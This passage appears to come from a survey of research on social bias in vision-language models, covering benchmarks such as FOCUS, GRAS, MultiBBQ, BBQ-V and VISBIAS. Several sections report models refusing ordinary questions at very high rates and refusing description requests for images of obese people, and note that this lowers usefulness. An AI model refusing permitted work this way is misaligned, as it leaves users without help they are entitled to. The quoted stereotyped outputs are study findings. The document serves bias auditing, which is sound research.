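*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) kept the surroundings fixed by editing only the faces in real photographs. Chen, Huang and colleagues chose 48 workplace pictures, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used an AI image editor from Google to make ten versions of each picture, covering five racial groups and two genders. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, has 480 images.

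The researchers tested the edits and found that average changes were about six times as large inside the face as outside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. The facial expression drifted in 12% of the images, but leaving these out hardly changed which groups the models preferred. Some edits also put a woman's face on a man's body or the reverse. These mismatches inflated the gender gap on a question about salary. The gap also appeared in images where face and body agreed, but it was about a third larger in the mismatched ones.

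The accompanying benchmark, REFLECT, has three tasks. In the first, a model sees two versions of one photograph and is asked which person seems to earn more, which seems better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. In the second, it sees one picture and picks a salary bracket or level of education from a list. In the third, it acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary in dollars from a picture and a short biography.

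Ten groups make 45 pairings. The table gives the share of these pairings in which a model chose one group over the other more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Earns more | Better educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The direction of the bias changed with the question. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. For income, they often favoured white men and rarely chose Black women. In the multiple-choice task, they generally put men in higher salary brackets. GPT-5 and Llama assigned more education to women, but Qwen assigned more to men.

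The pattern differed again in the salary recommendations, where Llama showed a clear overall effect of race (p < 0.001), but the evidence was borderline for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) and absent for Gemini (p = 0.47). None of the three showed a clear overall effect of gender. Opposite effects in different jobs can cancel out in an overall result, and Gemini did show significant race effects for cooks, nurses and teachers. Even so, GPT-5's near-certain choices in the first task did not predict its salary recommendations.

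The format explains part of the contrast. A choice between two people allows no tie, so a consistent one-dollar difference can produce the same win rate as a difference of $50,000. The wording of the first task matters at least as much, because the models were told to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model can describe society's prejudices accurately without acting on them. The first task is therefore good evidence that these models have learned the stereotypes, and the salary task is better evidence of how they might treat a candidate.

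The results also depend on the editing software. Chen and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice task on 12 of the photographs with an editor from OpenAI. In five of 12 comparisons, the two editors agreed on the direction of the gap only half the time, as chance would produce. The check was small, but it is a reason not to rely on one editor for a claim about a particular group in a particular job. The number of photographs also limits the precision of the results. When the researchers resampled the original pictures to estimate uncertainty, the average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and multiple-choice question, and the race gap in four.

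### The same question in other words

A fixed prompt makes the comparison within each pair fair, but the result may hold only for that prompt. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called GRAS. The researchers showed five small open models 5,010 photographs of faces and asked about each of 100 personality traits in five ways, including "Is the person in the image rude?", "Does the person look rude?" and "Can this person be described as rude?" Each model received about 2.5 million queries. The researchers recorded the probability of "Yes", which can reveal leanings too small to change the model's answer.

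The wording changed these probabilities significantly, and in one example a model gave different answers to the five questions about the same picture. The questions are not exactly equivalent, since someone can look rude and be kind. A more serious limitation is that a new wording can make "Yes" more likely for everyone without changing the difference between groups. An auditor has to calculate D separately for each version of the prompt to learn whether the measured bias depends on the wording.

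Some results change little when the prompt changes. In a small test with FOCUS, Chen and colleagues varied whether they described the two pictures as showing the same person or different people, and the models' choices flipped in less than 3% of comparisons. In another test, asking for a short reason along with each multiple-choice answer changed 14% of the salary answers and 18% of the education answers, but the overall distributions barely changed.

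GRAS also gives each model a bias score, which is harder to interpret. For each of gender, race, age and skin tone, Malik and colleagues count how many of the 100 traits show a statistically significant difference between groups under at least one of five wordings, then average the four counts. All five models scored between 98 and 100. A perfectly unbiased model would not score 0, which the researchers describe as the ideal, because some differences would pass the p ≤ 0.05 threshold by chance. With five tests per trait, it would score about 23 if the tests were independent and about 5 if they always agreed.

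A score near 100 doesn't show that the bias is large, either, because with enough photographs even a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant. The photographs are also unmatched, and the researchers did not control for facial expression, an obvious cue for whether someone looks friendly.

The direction of the differences is more informative. Every model gave Middle Eastern faces an above-average probability of "Yes" for at least 88% of the negative traits, under at least one wording. For women, the figure was 0% in four models and 6% in the fifth. This agreement across models is hard to explain by chance alone, although it could partly come from using the same photographs for all five.

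### Refusals that look like fairness

A model that declines to answer can't give a stereotyped answer, so an audit that ignores refusals may rate it as fair. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse, using 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 81% and 100%, and three open models between 35% and 94%. A 97% refusal rate on 300 prompts leaves nine answers to analyse.

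The researchers counted "Unsure" as a refusal because it gave them nothing to compare. But "Unsure" is the right answer when the image doesn't settle the question, so an audit has to distinguish "Unsure" answers that reflect missing evidence from those that avoid the subject.

*Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues, introduces MultiBBQ, a benchmark that makes this distinction. It adapts BBQ, a text-only test built around documented stereotypes. Each item shows two people and asks, for example, which one started a fight. The model can choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "Unknown". In the ambiguous versions, "Unknown" is correct. In another version, the text says who did it, and the model should name that person whether or not the answer fits a stereotype.

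MultiBBQ's fairness score is the share of correct answers. Its bias score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype when the evidence is missing or contradicts it. Both scores count every response, including "Unknown". A bias score based only on answers that name someone would be 100% for a model that answers "Unknown" 98 times and gives a stereotyped answer twice.

| Model | Fair answers, image only, ambiguous | Fair answers, image and text, ambiguous | Fair answers when the text settles the question |
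|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 99.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 99.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8% | 94.2% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6.0% | 9.0% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o would rank first in an audit that used only ambiguous images, but it often answered "Unknown" even when the text had settled the question. The researchers combined the three results into a total that depends mostly on the worst one. GPT-4o's total was about 70% on gender and 75% on age, but only 25% on race and 27% on religion. Its bias score for race was 1%, so most of its failures on race were refusals or other errors that did not follow the stereotype, and the bias score alone would not have revealed them. By contrast, LLaVA-1.6-13B usually named someone whether or not it had evidence.

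Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by making requests that are unrelated to the photograph. The user says "I've attached my photo" and then asks for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. This gives models no reason to refuse, and none did in their tests. If the stories or explanations differ with the user's apparent gender or race, the face has influenced a task it is irrelevant to.

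The story score measures how far an attribute is from being evenly split between groups. With two groups of equal size, if 80% of the nurses in the stories appear in those written for women, the share is 30 points away from an even split, and the score is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers average these scores across jobs, personalities and other attributes. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender, and the 16 open models scored between 21 and 48. Model rankings on the three tasks were only weakly correlated (−0.11 to 0.21), so a model that does well on one task may not do well on the others.

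The story scores probably overstate the bias somewhat. A job that appears in only one story scores 100, so rare jobs can raise the average even if the model ignores the photograph. The method also measures how a model treats a user whose picture it has seen, not how it describes a stranger in a picture, so a security company would still have to test the descriptions.

### Real photographs or generated ones

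MultiBBQ uses generated images so that the two people can differ in a single trait, such as gender, while their apparent race, religion and age stay the same. For *BBQ-V*, Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025) started from the same text-only test but searched the web for photographs of two or more people that fitted the written scenes. They built 14,144 questions from 4,497 pictures. They argue that generated images often miss the social context. In their example, a generated scene outside a courthouse looked like a picture of two close friends.

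The researchers also replaced part of their dataset with generated images. In sensitive categories such as race, the scores differed by 19.9% for Gemma-3-12B and 13.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores therefore depend on the images, but the comparison doesn't establish whether real or generated images give the more accurate result, because the two sets also differ in clothing, pose and setting. In the real photographs, the researchers blurred every face to protect privacy, which removes some of the cues that the test concerns and leaves the model to rely more on hair, dress and surroundings.

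Chen and colleagues report that the ranking of models on MultiBBQ carried over to real-world images. A ranking can carry over even if the scores change, so generated images may be good enough for comparing models but weak evidence of how often a model will stereotype people in actual footage.

| Images | Used by | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of single faces | Malik and colleagues (GRAS) | Large numbers of real people | Groups may differ in expression, setting and dress |
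| Web photographs of several people | Narnaware and colleagues (BBQ-V) | Realistic social scenes | No matched versions, and blurred faces |
| Generated scenes | Chen and colleagues (MultiBBQ) | Close control over each trait | The generator's own biases and errors |
| Real photographs with edited faces | Chen and colleagues (FOCUS) | Same scene for every group | Few scenes, and results that vary with the editor |

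Asking the same questions without an image is an easy check on all of these designs. When Narnaware and colleagues did this, scores rose from 74% to 89% for Phi-4-Multimodal and from 43% to 63% for Llama 3.2 11B, where a higher score means fewer biased or unsupported answers. Without a picture, the models more often responded that the answer couldn't be known. The researchers conclude that visual input amplifies stereotypes. A simpler possibility is that a picture makes a model more likely to guess, and that some guesses follow stereotypes while others are merely unsupported. Only a comparison between matched groups could distinguish these explanations.

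### Multiple choice or free text

Models tested on BBQ-V normally give a free-text answer with reasons. When Narnaware and colleagues gave them three options instead, InternVL3's score rose from 58% to 73% and GPT-4o's from 75% to 82%. One option was that the answer could not be determined. A model can pick this from a list even if it would never have written it unprompted, and the researchers suspect that some models picked it almost at random.

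OpenAI's testers had found that forced choices brought out stereotypes in early versions of GPT-4V. Whether a forced choice raises or lowers the apparent bias thus seems to depend heavily on whether the list includes an option to avoid choosing. The two formats also give different results on PAIRS, the image set by Fraser and Kiritchenko.

Both formats are useful in an audit. Forced choice efficiently tests whether a model has learned an association, and its answers need no interpretation. Free text is closer to what a user of a captioning or security system will read. It can also contain an accusation that the test's designers did not think to include as an option, which is the kind of unsupported inference that matters most in those systems.

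### Who scores the free text

Reading thousands of descriptions takes a lot of work, so researchers often have another AI model score them. For BBQ-V, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5 for fairness, stereotyping, other assumptions, recognition of ambiguity and faithfulness to the image. Human experts marked 1,000 answers by the same rules, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The paper calls this "inter-annotator agreement", so it is unclear whether the figure compares the experts with the AI judge or with each other. Only agreement between the experts and the AI judge would be evidence that the judge is reliable. The researchers also report consistent results with a judge from a different developer, which makes it less likely that GPT-4.1-mini favoured OpenAI's own models.

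Hirota and colleagues gave their AI judge the narrower task of picking the more technical of two explanations. It agreed with human evaluators in 97 of 100 cases. The judge had no information about the users' race or gender, so it could not score the groups differently on that basis. An auditor of image descriptions can do the same by replacing "a Black man" or "a white man" with "a person" before scoring.

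Agreement of 97% may not be enough, because a counterfactual audit can depend on very few cases. In the invented audit, a judge that mislabelled 3% of the 400 versions of scenes would make 12 errors, and the whole finding rests on 18 scenes. Random errors would mostly obscure a real difference, but errors that fall more often on one group could create a false one. People should therefore read the descriptions for every scene whose two versions got different labels, along with a random sample of the rest to catch differences the judge missed. Human readers have stereotypes too, so at least two should score each description without knowing who was in the picture.

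### What an audit has to report

A reader who wants to rely on an audit needs enough detail to judge how far the result extends. At a minimum, the auditors should give:

- the number of independent scenes, separately from the number of images and runs (the 2,160 comparisons per question in FOCUS come from 48 photographs);
- the source of the images, the editor or generator, and the share of pairs that failed a human check;
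- the exact model version, settings and date, and every wording of the prompt they tried, including those that showed no difference;
- the rates for each group as well as the difference between them, with a confidence interval;
- refusals and "can't tell" answers for each group, including whether the evidence justified them;
- the scoring rules, and the judge's error rate for each group.

Refusals can distort an audit that drops incomplete pairs. Chen and colleagues discarded 19% of their head-to-head comparisons, and 35% of the ones that asked whom the model would approach, mostly because of refusals. On that question, the share they could keep varied by about 11 percentage points between racial groups. In the invented audit, the surplus against person A is only ten scenes, so a dozen missing pairs could hide or produce it.

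The test images should also match the quality of the images the model will process in use. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the images lowered fairness scores, as did quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Results from an audit of the full model on clean portraits may not hold for a compressed version that processes night footage from a cheap camera.

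Finally, any report of the difference between groups should include the error rate. In the invented audit, the model called both people threatening in 30 scenes. If nothing in those scenes showed a threat, the model made 60 unfounded accusations, none of which affect the five-point difference.

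## How do descriptions change with the person in the picture?

Most requests to a VLM mention nothing sensitive. A user asks for a caption, keywords or a story, and the model writes what seems likely about the person in the picture. In a very large test of such requests, apparent race and gender changed plain descriptions very little. The differences grew when the request called for a judgement of character, and in those cases physical traits such as body weight mattered more than race.

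### Small differences on average, insults at the extreme

That test, by Howard and colleagues, produced 57 million responses. The researchers used 171,000 generated images in matched sets. Each set showed one scene, such as a plumber at work, with a different person in every image. Some sets varied race and gender, and others varied race or gender along with a physical trait (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). The researchers gave the images to five open models from 2023 and 2024, and a smaller sample to GPT-4o.

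An automated tool called Perspective scored each response for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. For each set, the researchers calculated

MaxToxicity = highest score in the set − lowest score in the set

The table gives the value that the worst tenth of the sets reached or exceeded for each of two prompts. One prompt asked for a description of the image, and the other asked for five keywords about the person's characteristics.

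| Model | Description: race and gender vary | Description: physical trait and gender vary | Keywords: race and gender vary | Keywords: physical trait and gender vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
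| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The keyword request produced larger gaps than the description request, probably because a keyword has to characterise the person, while a description can list the furniture. Part of every figure comes from random variation between runs, and that part is greater in larger sets. But set size doesn't explain why physical traits mattered more than race, because the physical-trait sets were smaller, with 10 images each compared with 12 in the race and gender sets.

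Images of Black people and obese people drew a larger share of the most toxic responses than expected by chance. Black people appeared in 2 of the 12 images in each set (17%), but those images drew 40–50% of the most toxic responses. Obese people appeared in 20% of the images in their sets, and those images drew 60–80%.

The scoring tool, Perspective, may have added to the racial gap. Three of the researchers read 50 responses that mentioned a Black person and found that Perspective had marked some as toxic only because they mentioned race together with a weapon, as in a description of an armed police officer. On real photographs, responses from BakLLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 7B were still clearly more toxic about Black people than about anyone else. For the other three open models, toxicity scores differed by a few hundredths of a point at most.

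GPT-4o refused the keyword request for 4–6% of the images of obese people, about five times its rate for the other physical groups. These refusals partly explain its lower toxicity. They protect people from insults but also make the model less useful to anyone whose picture includes an obese person.

Other effects were milder and more common. The researchers counted words associated with competence in the keyword responses, and every model used the fewest for pictures of obese and old people. This difference appeared in the averages, so it affected ordinary responses as well as the rare offensive ones. When asked to invent a backstory, LLaVA-1.5 7B also generated three times as much text for white women as for Indian women.

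The numerical ratings changed least. The models gave most groups similar scores for job performance and desirability as a candidate. Obese people were the main exception, with lower ratings for performance, competence and warmth. An audit that used only the ratings would have missed most of the racial stereotypes in the models' free text.

The researchers also tested the language models that the open VLMs were built on. They replaced each picture with a sentence naming the person's traits and occupation, and the toxicity gaps followed a similar pattern (correlations of 0.50 to 0.77). Most of the VLMs had larger gaps than their language models. Bias in the language models therefore carried over to the VLMs, and training on images often seems to have added to it.

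### Which words go with which people

To find stereotypes that a toxicity score would miss, Howard and colleagues searched for words that a model used unusually often for one group. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often a word appears for the group with how often it appears overall:

PMI = log [P(word | group) ÷ P(word)]

GPT-4o then picked out the words that could reinforce a stereotype, and human reviewers agreed with 82% of its choices. The lists for Black men included "rapper", "basketball" and "jail". The lists for young Asian people included "studious" and "quiet", and those for obese Latino people included "lazy" and "unprofessional". LLaVA-1.5 7B gave "terrorist" as one keyword for a Middle Eastern person.

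PMI doesn't measure how common these words are. A word that rises from 4 to 40 uses per million scores the same as one that rises from 400 to 4,000. Howard and colleagues describe most responses as neutral towards race and gender, so the lists are better evidence of what the models can produce than of what a typical user will read. A rare word can still do damage. If an accusation appears in one of every million descriptions, a service that writes ten million descriptions a day would produce it ten times a day.

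In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined longer descriptions from five VLMs and from Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures. They selected ten photographs from Google Images for each combination of five racial groups, two genders and seven occupations, or 700 in total. Each system described every photograph 16 times, for a total of 11,200 descriptions per system.

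The researchers analysed the text with a method called Marked Words, named for the idea that people treat some groups as the default and attach a label to everyone else, as in "a doctor" and "a female doctor". White people and men were the default, or "unmarked", groups. The method compares how often each word appears in descriptions of another group and of the default group, and keeps the words with a statistically significant difference. The researchers also listed the words that distinguished descriptions of the default groups. The table gives some of the words for three models.

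| People in the photographs | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | asian, desk, laptop | desk, laptop, statue | asian, laptop, desk |
| Black | african, american, braids | fire, tattoos, braids | africanamerican, black, curly |
| Hispanic | bakery, books, engine | books, truck, bakery | hispanic, engine, baker |
| Middle Eastern | hijab, cultural, headscarf | hijab, headscarf, cultural | hijab, quiet, unwavering |
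| White | gown, pasta, seafood | herbs, wig, pasta | blond, wig, pasta |

GPT-4V and Gemini named the race of Asian and Black people often enough for it to appear on their word lists. "White" was on none of the lists for white people, and Huang and colleagues report that the models named white people's race far less often. GPT-4o's lists contain no racial label for any group, so it either labeled race more evenly across groups or mentioned it less. All six systems marked gender for both women and men, with words such as "she", "her" and "woman" at the top of the lists for women and "he", "his" and "man" at the top of those for men.

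Much of the rest probably reflects what the photographs showed. The word "pasta" was probably linked to white people because some of the white cooks were making it, and "hijab" is an accurate word for a visible garment. Gemini's lists include "embiid" and "nowitzki", the surnames of two basketball players. Each racial group had 140 photographs, and a plate of pasta in one of them could count 16 times, so the significance test overstates the strength of the evidence. The absence of the word "white" is harder to explain this way, because it was missing from descriptions of all kinds of scenes.

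Huang and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Midjourney showed the strongest biases, mainly towards Middle Eastern and Black people. They base this on the tone of the descriptions and on a count of words from published lists of stereotypes. In describing Black people, Gemini used 12.9 words per thousand from the list for that group, compared with 6.9 to 8.3 for the other four VLMs. But Gemini also described Black people more positively and less negatively than any other racial group. The two measures therefore give conflicting results for Gemini, and flattering text can still be stereotyped. Comparing word counts between groups is less informative, because each group has its own list and some lists contain more everyday words.

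The same study shows that a model's refusals reveal little about how it describes people. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini declined to answer at least 98.8% of multiple-choice questions about the income, education, politics and religion of the people in the photographs. All three described the same photographs when asked, and two of them volunteered people's race.

### Who gets described correctly

A description can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VIGNETTE* with over 30 million images, each showing two people side by side. They used an image generator to make pictures of people of 167 identities, defined by traits such as age, nationality, religion, disability or occupation, across 75 activities, and then joined the pictures in pairs. The 30 million images therefore combine roughly 24,000 separate pictures, so the number of pairs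 is a poor guide to how precise the results are.

VIGNETTE has four types of multiple-choice question:

- Factuality questions ask what a person is doing, or which person is doing a given activity.
- Perception questions ask who is better at the activity, struggles with it, enjoys it or hates it.
- Stereotyping questions use portraits without any activity and ask, for example, which person is dishonest.
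- Decision questions ask whom to choose for a role, such as a cook.

Only the factuality questions have a correct answer in the picture. On these, Raj and colleagues report that three open models did better for socially dominant groups than for marginalised ones. Accuracy was high for people labelled athletic or healthy and for doctors and pilots, but low for disabled people, Sikhs, coal miners and people with psoriasis. If the models made the same errors in captions, they would more often attribute a disabled person's action to someone else or describe a different action.

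Marginalisation does not explain why the models also did badly on German and Greek people, people with glasses and clean-shaven people. The wording of the questions may partly explain these low scores. If one person is farming and the other is painting, a model asked what the German is doing must first decide which of them looks German. Human checkers could usually match the labels to the people in a sample of pairs, but they often relied on clothing and objects, which the image generator had chosen. A low score can therefore mean that the model missed the activity or that it failed to match stereotyped clothing to a nationality. The paper gives no overall accuracy figures for marginalised and dominant groups, so the size of the gap is unclear.

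Answers to the other questions did not form a simple ranking of groups. The models more often picked old, disabled, Indian and Middle Eastern people as struggling, though the pictures were not meant to show difficulty. They associated Black, Moroccan and Nepali people with negative stereotypes but often selected them for roles. The answer options may have affected these results, as they did in BBQ-V. According to the main text, the perception questions offered only the two people as answers, but according to an appendix, "both" and "none" were also available.

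Raj and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 pairs of people cooking, and asked only which person to select. The models favoured different identities. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about professors, maids and Argentinians. But the 200 people in these pairs were divided among dozens of identities, so each identity appeared only a few times, and an unbiased model choosing at random would also have produced very uneven selection rates. The test is too small to show whether the newer models are better or worse than the older ones.

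### What happens when a prompt mentions disability

A vision-language model can receive information about a person's disability from text as well as from the picture. A carer may mention a diagnosis, or a photograph may come with a profile that includes one. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested how such a mention changes the description of a person when the picture stays the same.

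They used the 200 generated images from PAIRS, which show people in matched scenes at work and in everyday life. The neutral prompt was "Describe the person in the image." Nine other prompts made the same request "considering they may have a" disability, each naming a different category, from hearing impairments to mental health disorders. Each of the 15 models therefore produced one neutral description of each image and nine to compare with it, which gave 1,800 comparisons per model.

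A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked each pair for inferences that the neutral description did not support, praise such as "brave" or "inspiring", pity, and refusals. On average, mentioning a disability led to unsupported inferences in 44% of the comparisons. The rate was 94% for Gemma 3 4B, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Grok 4. Open pity and inspirational language were much rarer, with no model above 14% for either.

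The examples show models treating visible details as symptoms. Grok 4 first used 94 words to describe a young woman reading in a library. After the prompt mentioned mental health disorders, it wrote 929 words, suggesting that her solitude might reflect depression, her concentration ADHD and her neat pile of books obsessive-compulsive disorder. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the skylights above a man with a clipboard as a possible cause of sensory overload. Gemma interpreted a flight attendant's upright posture as a way of coping with poor sight. A small model cited a man's "slurred speech" as evidence of a speech impediment, which a still photograph cannot show.

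The rate of unsupported inferences varied with the type of disability. They appeared in 73% of the comparisons for sensory and cognitive disorders, the category that includes autism and ADHD, and in 59% for hearing impairments. The rate for genetic and developmental disorders was only 23%, but models refused much more often in that category, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's overall rate was only 3%, partly because it refused in 42% of the comparisons, but the rate among the descriptions it did give would still have been only about 5%.

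These results depend heavily on the prompt, in which the user asks the model to consider a disability that the picture doesn't show. A model that then discusses how the disability might affect the scene is partly doing what the user requested, and Grok 4 labelled its analysis hypothetical. Without a control prompt that makes a neutral suggestion, such as that the person may be left-handed, the audit can't separate a specific problem with disability from a general tendency to elaborate on any hint. It also doesn't test how models describe a visible wheelchair, white cane or hearing aid.

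The judge was not given the images and treated the neutral description as the only source of facts. An accurate detail that appeared only in the second description could therefore count as speculation, and an error in both would go undetected. Panda and colleagues had two people check 120 responses, and the judge agreed with them about unsupported inferences 90% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72). All these responses concerned vision impairment, so agreement on responses about autism or depression remains untested. According to the abstract, the annotators had lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one who had worked with accessibility technologies and one sighted language researcher.

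The sentiment results are even weaker. The audit counts a description as worse if its score falls by at least 5%. The main results put GPT-4o's rate for loss of positive tone at 86%, but an appendix puts it at 29% using the same measure and threshold.

### Race and gender in the disability audit

Panda and colleagues report that race and gender amplified the effects of mentioning disability. Models speculated most about white men and least about Black women, whose descriptions stayed closest to visible details. Race made more difference than gender. Stereotyped and pitying language was rare overall, and the paper is inconsistent about whom it affected most. In one passage, the researchers report slightly more of it for white people, but in another they report that it fell disproportionately on women, particularly Black women.

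More speculation about white men is a bias against them if the invented details are symptoms and weaknesses. It could also mean that models attribute richer inner lives to white men and describe Black women more flatly, much as LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote longer backstories for white women than for Indian women. The audit doesn't separate these possibilities because it counts any unsupported inference, whether flattering or degrading. Safety training may be another cause, since a model that has learned to be careful when race is obvious could describe Black people more literally, but the audit didn't test this.

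### One added sentence and its effect

The simplest remedy was to add an instruction to the disability prompt to make the description "factual and neutral, avoiding assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments". The table shows the percentage of comparisons with unsupported inferences and refusals before and after the change.

| Model | Unsupported inference, before | Unsupported inference, after | Refusal, before | Refusal, after |
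|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 31.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 75.3 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 34.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 40.9 |

The average rate of unsupported inference across 14 of the models fell from 44% to 7%. The average excludes GPT-4o mini, whose results after the change are almost identical to GPT-4o's on every measure and may be a copying error. Stereotyped and pitying language nearly disappeared. Mistral's refusals also nearly disappeared, which suggests that the model could already describe these people but needed clearer permission.

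It is encouraging that one sentence helped so much, because developers can add it to every request without retraining the model. But the sentence also cancels the original prompt's invitation to speculate. Panda and colleagues didn't add it to the neutral prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would improve ordinary descriptions.

Howard and colleagues had less consistent results when they combined the keyword request with each of five versions of an instruction against judging people by appearance. When physical traits and gender varied, the best version lowered the toxicity gap in the worst tenth of sets by 0.16 to 0.21 for three models. It barely helped BakLLaVA, and all five versions made LLaVA-Gemma worse. LLaVA-Gemma was the smallest model, with two billion parameters, and may have been poor at following several instructions at once.

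Panda and colleagues also trained two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on pairs of captions drawn from 1,045 photographs that each showed one person. Whenever the judge objected to a caption written with the disability prompt, they used it as the rejected example and the neutral caption as the preferred one. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes the preferred caption more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers report that this reduced unsupported inference more than the added instruction did and eliminated stereotyped and pitying language, but they give no figures.

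The preferred captions are responses to a prompt that doesn't mention disability, so this kind of training could lead a model to omit the subject altogether. A useful test would check whether the trained models' captions still mention mobility aids that are visible in photographs.

### Should a description name race, gender or disability?

A sighted person can see the apparent race and gender of the people in a photograph, but a blind person who relies on a VLM learns only what the model's description includes. Zhao and colleagues noted that blind and low-vision people in earlier research wanted racial descriptors in some contexts. Someone reading about the first Black judge on a court would miss the point of a photograph described as "a person in a robe", and someone choosing a profile picture may want to know how other people will perceive them.

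Leaving these traits out can therefore cause harm, and Wang and colleagues include erasure among the harms of captions. Panda and colleagues cite Kapur and Kreiss, who argue that tests of image descriptions should centre on the preferences of disabled users instead of relying on sighted annotators. A sighted judge may find a detail intrusive or unnecessary because they can already see it.

The main argument against stating a person's identity in a description is that the model is guessing it from appearance. Sighted people make the same guesses, but they can see the features they based them on and reconsider. A blind user who reads "an Asian woman" gets only the conclusion, and may repeat it to the person described.

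The second objection is that captions mention race unevenly, which is a form of demographic bias even when every label is right. If captions describe "a Black doctor" and "an Asian doctor" but call a white doctor just "a doctor", readers learn to assume that a doctor is white unless told otherwise. The marked words in VISBIAS suggest that GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro did something like this. A developer can measure it by comparing how often a model's captions mention race for each group.

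A rule of never naming race would remove the unevenness, but it would not serve the reader of the story about the judge. Naming race for everyone would treat groups alike but require more guesses, many of them irrelevant to the user. Describing visible features, such as skin tone, hair and clothing, keeps the text closer to what the picture shows, though models can do this unevenly too. Llama 3.2's marked words for Black people included "skin" and "dark", while its list for white people had no word for skin.

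For disability, Panda and colleagues draw on disability rights, accessibility and journalism guidelines. Their first principle is to mention disability only if it is visible or necessary for understanding the scene, and to describe it factually when it is both visible and relevant. "A woman using a wheelchair crosses the street" meets this standard. "A woman confined to a wheelchair" adds pity, and "a paralysed woman" adds a diagnosis. A describer can write "a man with a white cane" but can't tell from the cane how much he can see. The researchers use person-first language, such as "a person with a disability", but acknowledge that preferences differ between communities.

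This principle is hard to apply because what is relevant depends on the user. A wheelchair may be irrelevant to a news editor writing about a conference but important to a blind wheelchair user who wants to know whether the venue is accessible. A sensible default is to describe visible features in equal detail for everyone and to leave out race, gender and diagnoses unless the context calls for them. If a user then asks about apparent race or gender, the model can describe how the person appears, say which visible features it is relying on, and say when the picture isn't enough to tell. This default means the user has to ask an extra question. A saved preference would avoid that for people who want the details every time, but the model would still have to apply it equally to everyone in the picture.

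## Do the models report correctly who did what to whom?

A model can describe everyone's appearance even-handedly and still accuse the wrong person, because reporting an event also requires it to say correctly who did what to whom. How well models do this depends heavily on the scene. Many current models can tell who is pushing whom in a simple picture of two people, but in a test on short clips of real aggression, the best of 17 models answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It is harder to tell whether these errors affect some groups more than others, because the main test of role assignment has no results by race, and the best-known test of race and crime uses pictures for which there is no correct answer.

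### Innocent or criminal

That test of race and crime is part of PAIRS, the image set that Fraser and Kiritchenko generated in 2023. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions, which show a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the scenarios can be read as either criminal or innocent. In one, a person stands by the window of a house, and in others the person wears a ski mask or holds handfuls of cash.

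The researchers asked four open models of the time to choose between interpretations, with questions such as "Is this person a homeowner or a burglar?" They ran each question three times, which gave 60 answers per racial group for each model. None of the models showed a statistically significant racial difference.

The same models then responded to six open-ended prompts about the same pictures, including requests for a description, a story and a first-person account. The researchers found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenarios. When the picture showed a Black man in an orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence, all four models associated him with crime or prison. Three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. In two other scenarios, one with a baseball bat and one with a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl described guns that were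 not in the pictures of Black subjects. But in the ski mask scenario, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal. Five scenarios produced no obvious differences.

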